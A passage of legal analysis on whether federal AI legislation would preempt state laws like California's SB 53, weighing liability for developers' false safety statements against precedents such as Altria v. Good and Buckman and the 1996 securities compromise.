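Suppose a developer states, without having measured it, that its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, when they actually block 70%. California could argue that the statement was unreasonable and violated SB 53's rule against false statements. If Congress replaced that rule with the FRONTIER Act's rule for public reports, the government would probably have to prove that the developer knew the figure was wrong. Preemption could therefore weaken liability even if developers had to publish the same information.

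California's suit against OpenAI might survive federal preemption because it rests on a general law against unfair business practices. The federal cigarette labeling law bars states from imposing certain health-based requirements on cigarette advertising, but in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court let smokers sue under Maine's general ban on deceptive practices over claims that "light" cigarettes were less harmful. The outcome for AI would depend on the wording of the federal law. OpenAI's proposal would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that Khan expects to cause years of litigation unless Congress defines it precisely.

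Federal law can also bar state-law claims over false statements to a federal agency. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients alleged that a consultant had lied to the Food and Drug Administration to get bone screws approved. The Supreme Court threw out their state-law claims because policing fraud against a federal agency is the federal government's job. By the same reasoning, if developers filed their risk reports confidentially with the Commerce Department, states and injured people might be unable to sue over lies in them, even if Congress hadn't mentioned preemption.

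Preempting state law wouldn't affect investors' claims under Section 11 and Rule 10b-5, which are federal. The people injured at the concert would have more to lose from preemption. OpenAI's proposal supports liability for severe harm without a blanket safe harbor, but Khan notes that this is only a principle and that the proposal leaves Congress to write the standard.

Congress compromised on securities in 1996, when it stopped states from requiring separate registration of shares listed on the main national exchanges but let state officials continue to prosecute fraud. Two years later, it barred most large class actions for securities fraud under state law. An AI statute could similarly give developers one national filing while letting state attorneys general punish false statements in it. To avoid the problem in *Buckman*, Congress would have to give them that power explicitly, including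 over the filing's confidential parts.
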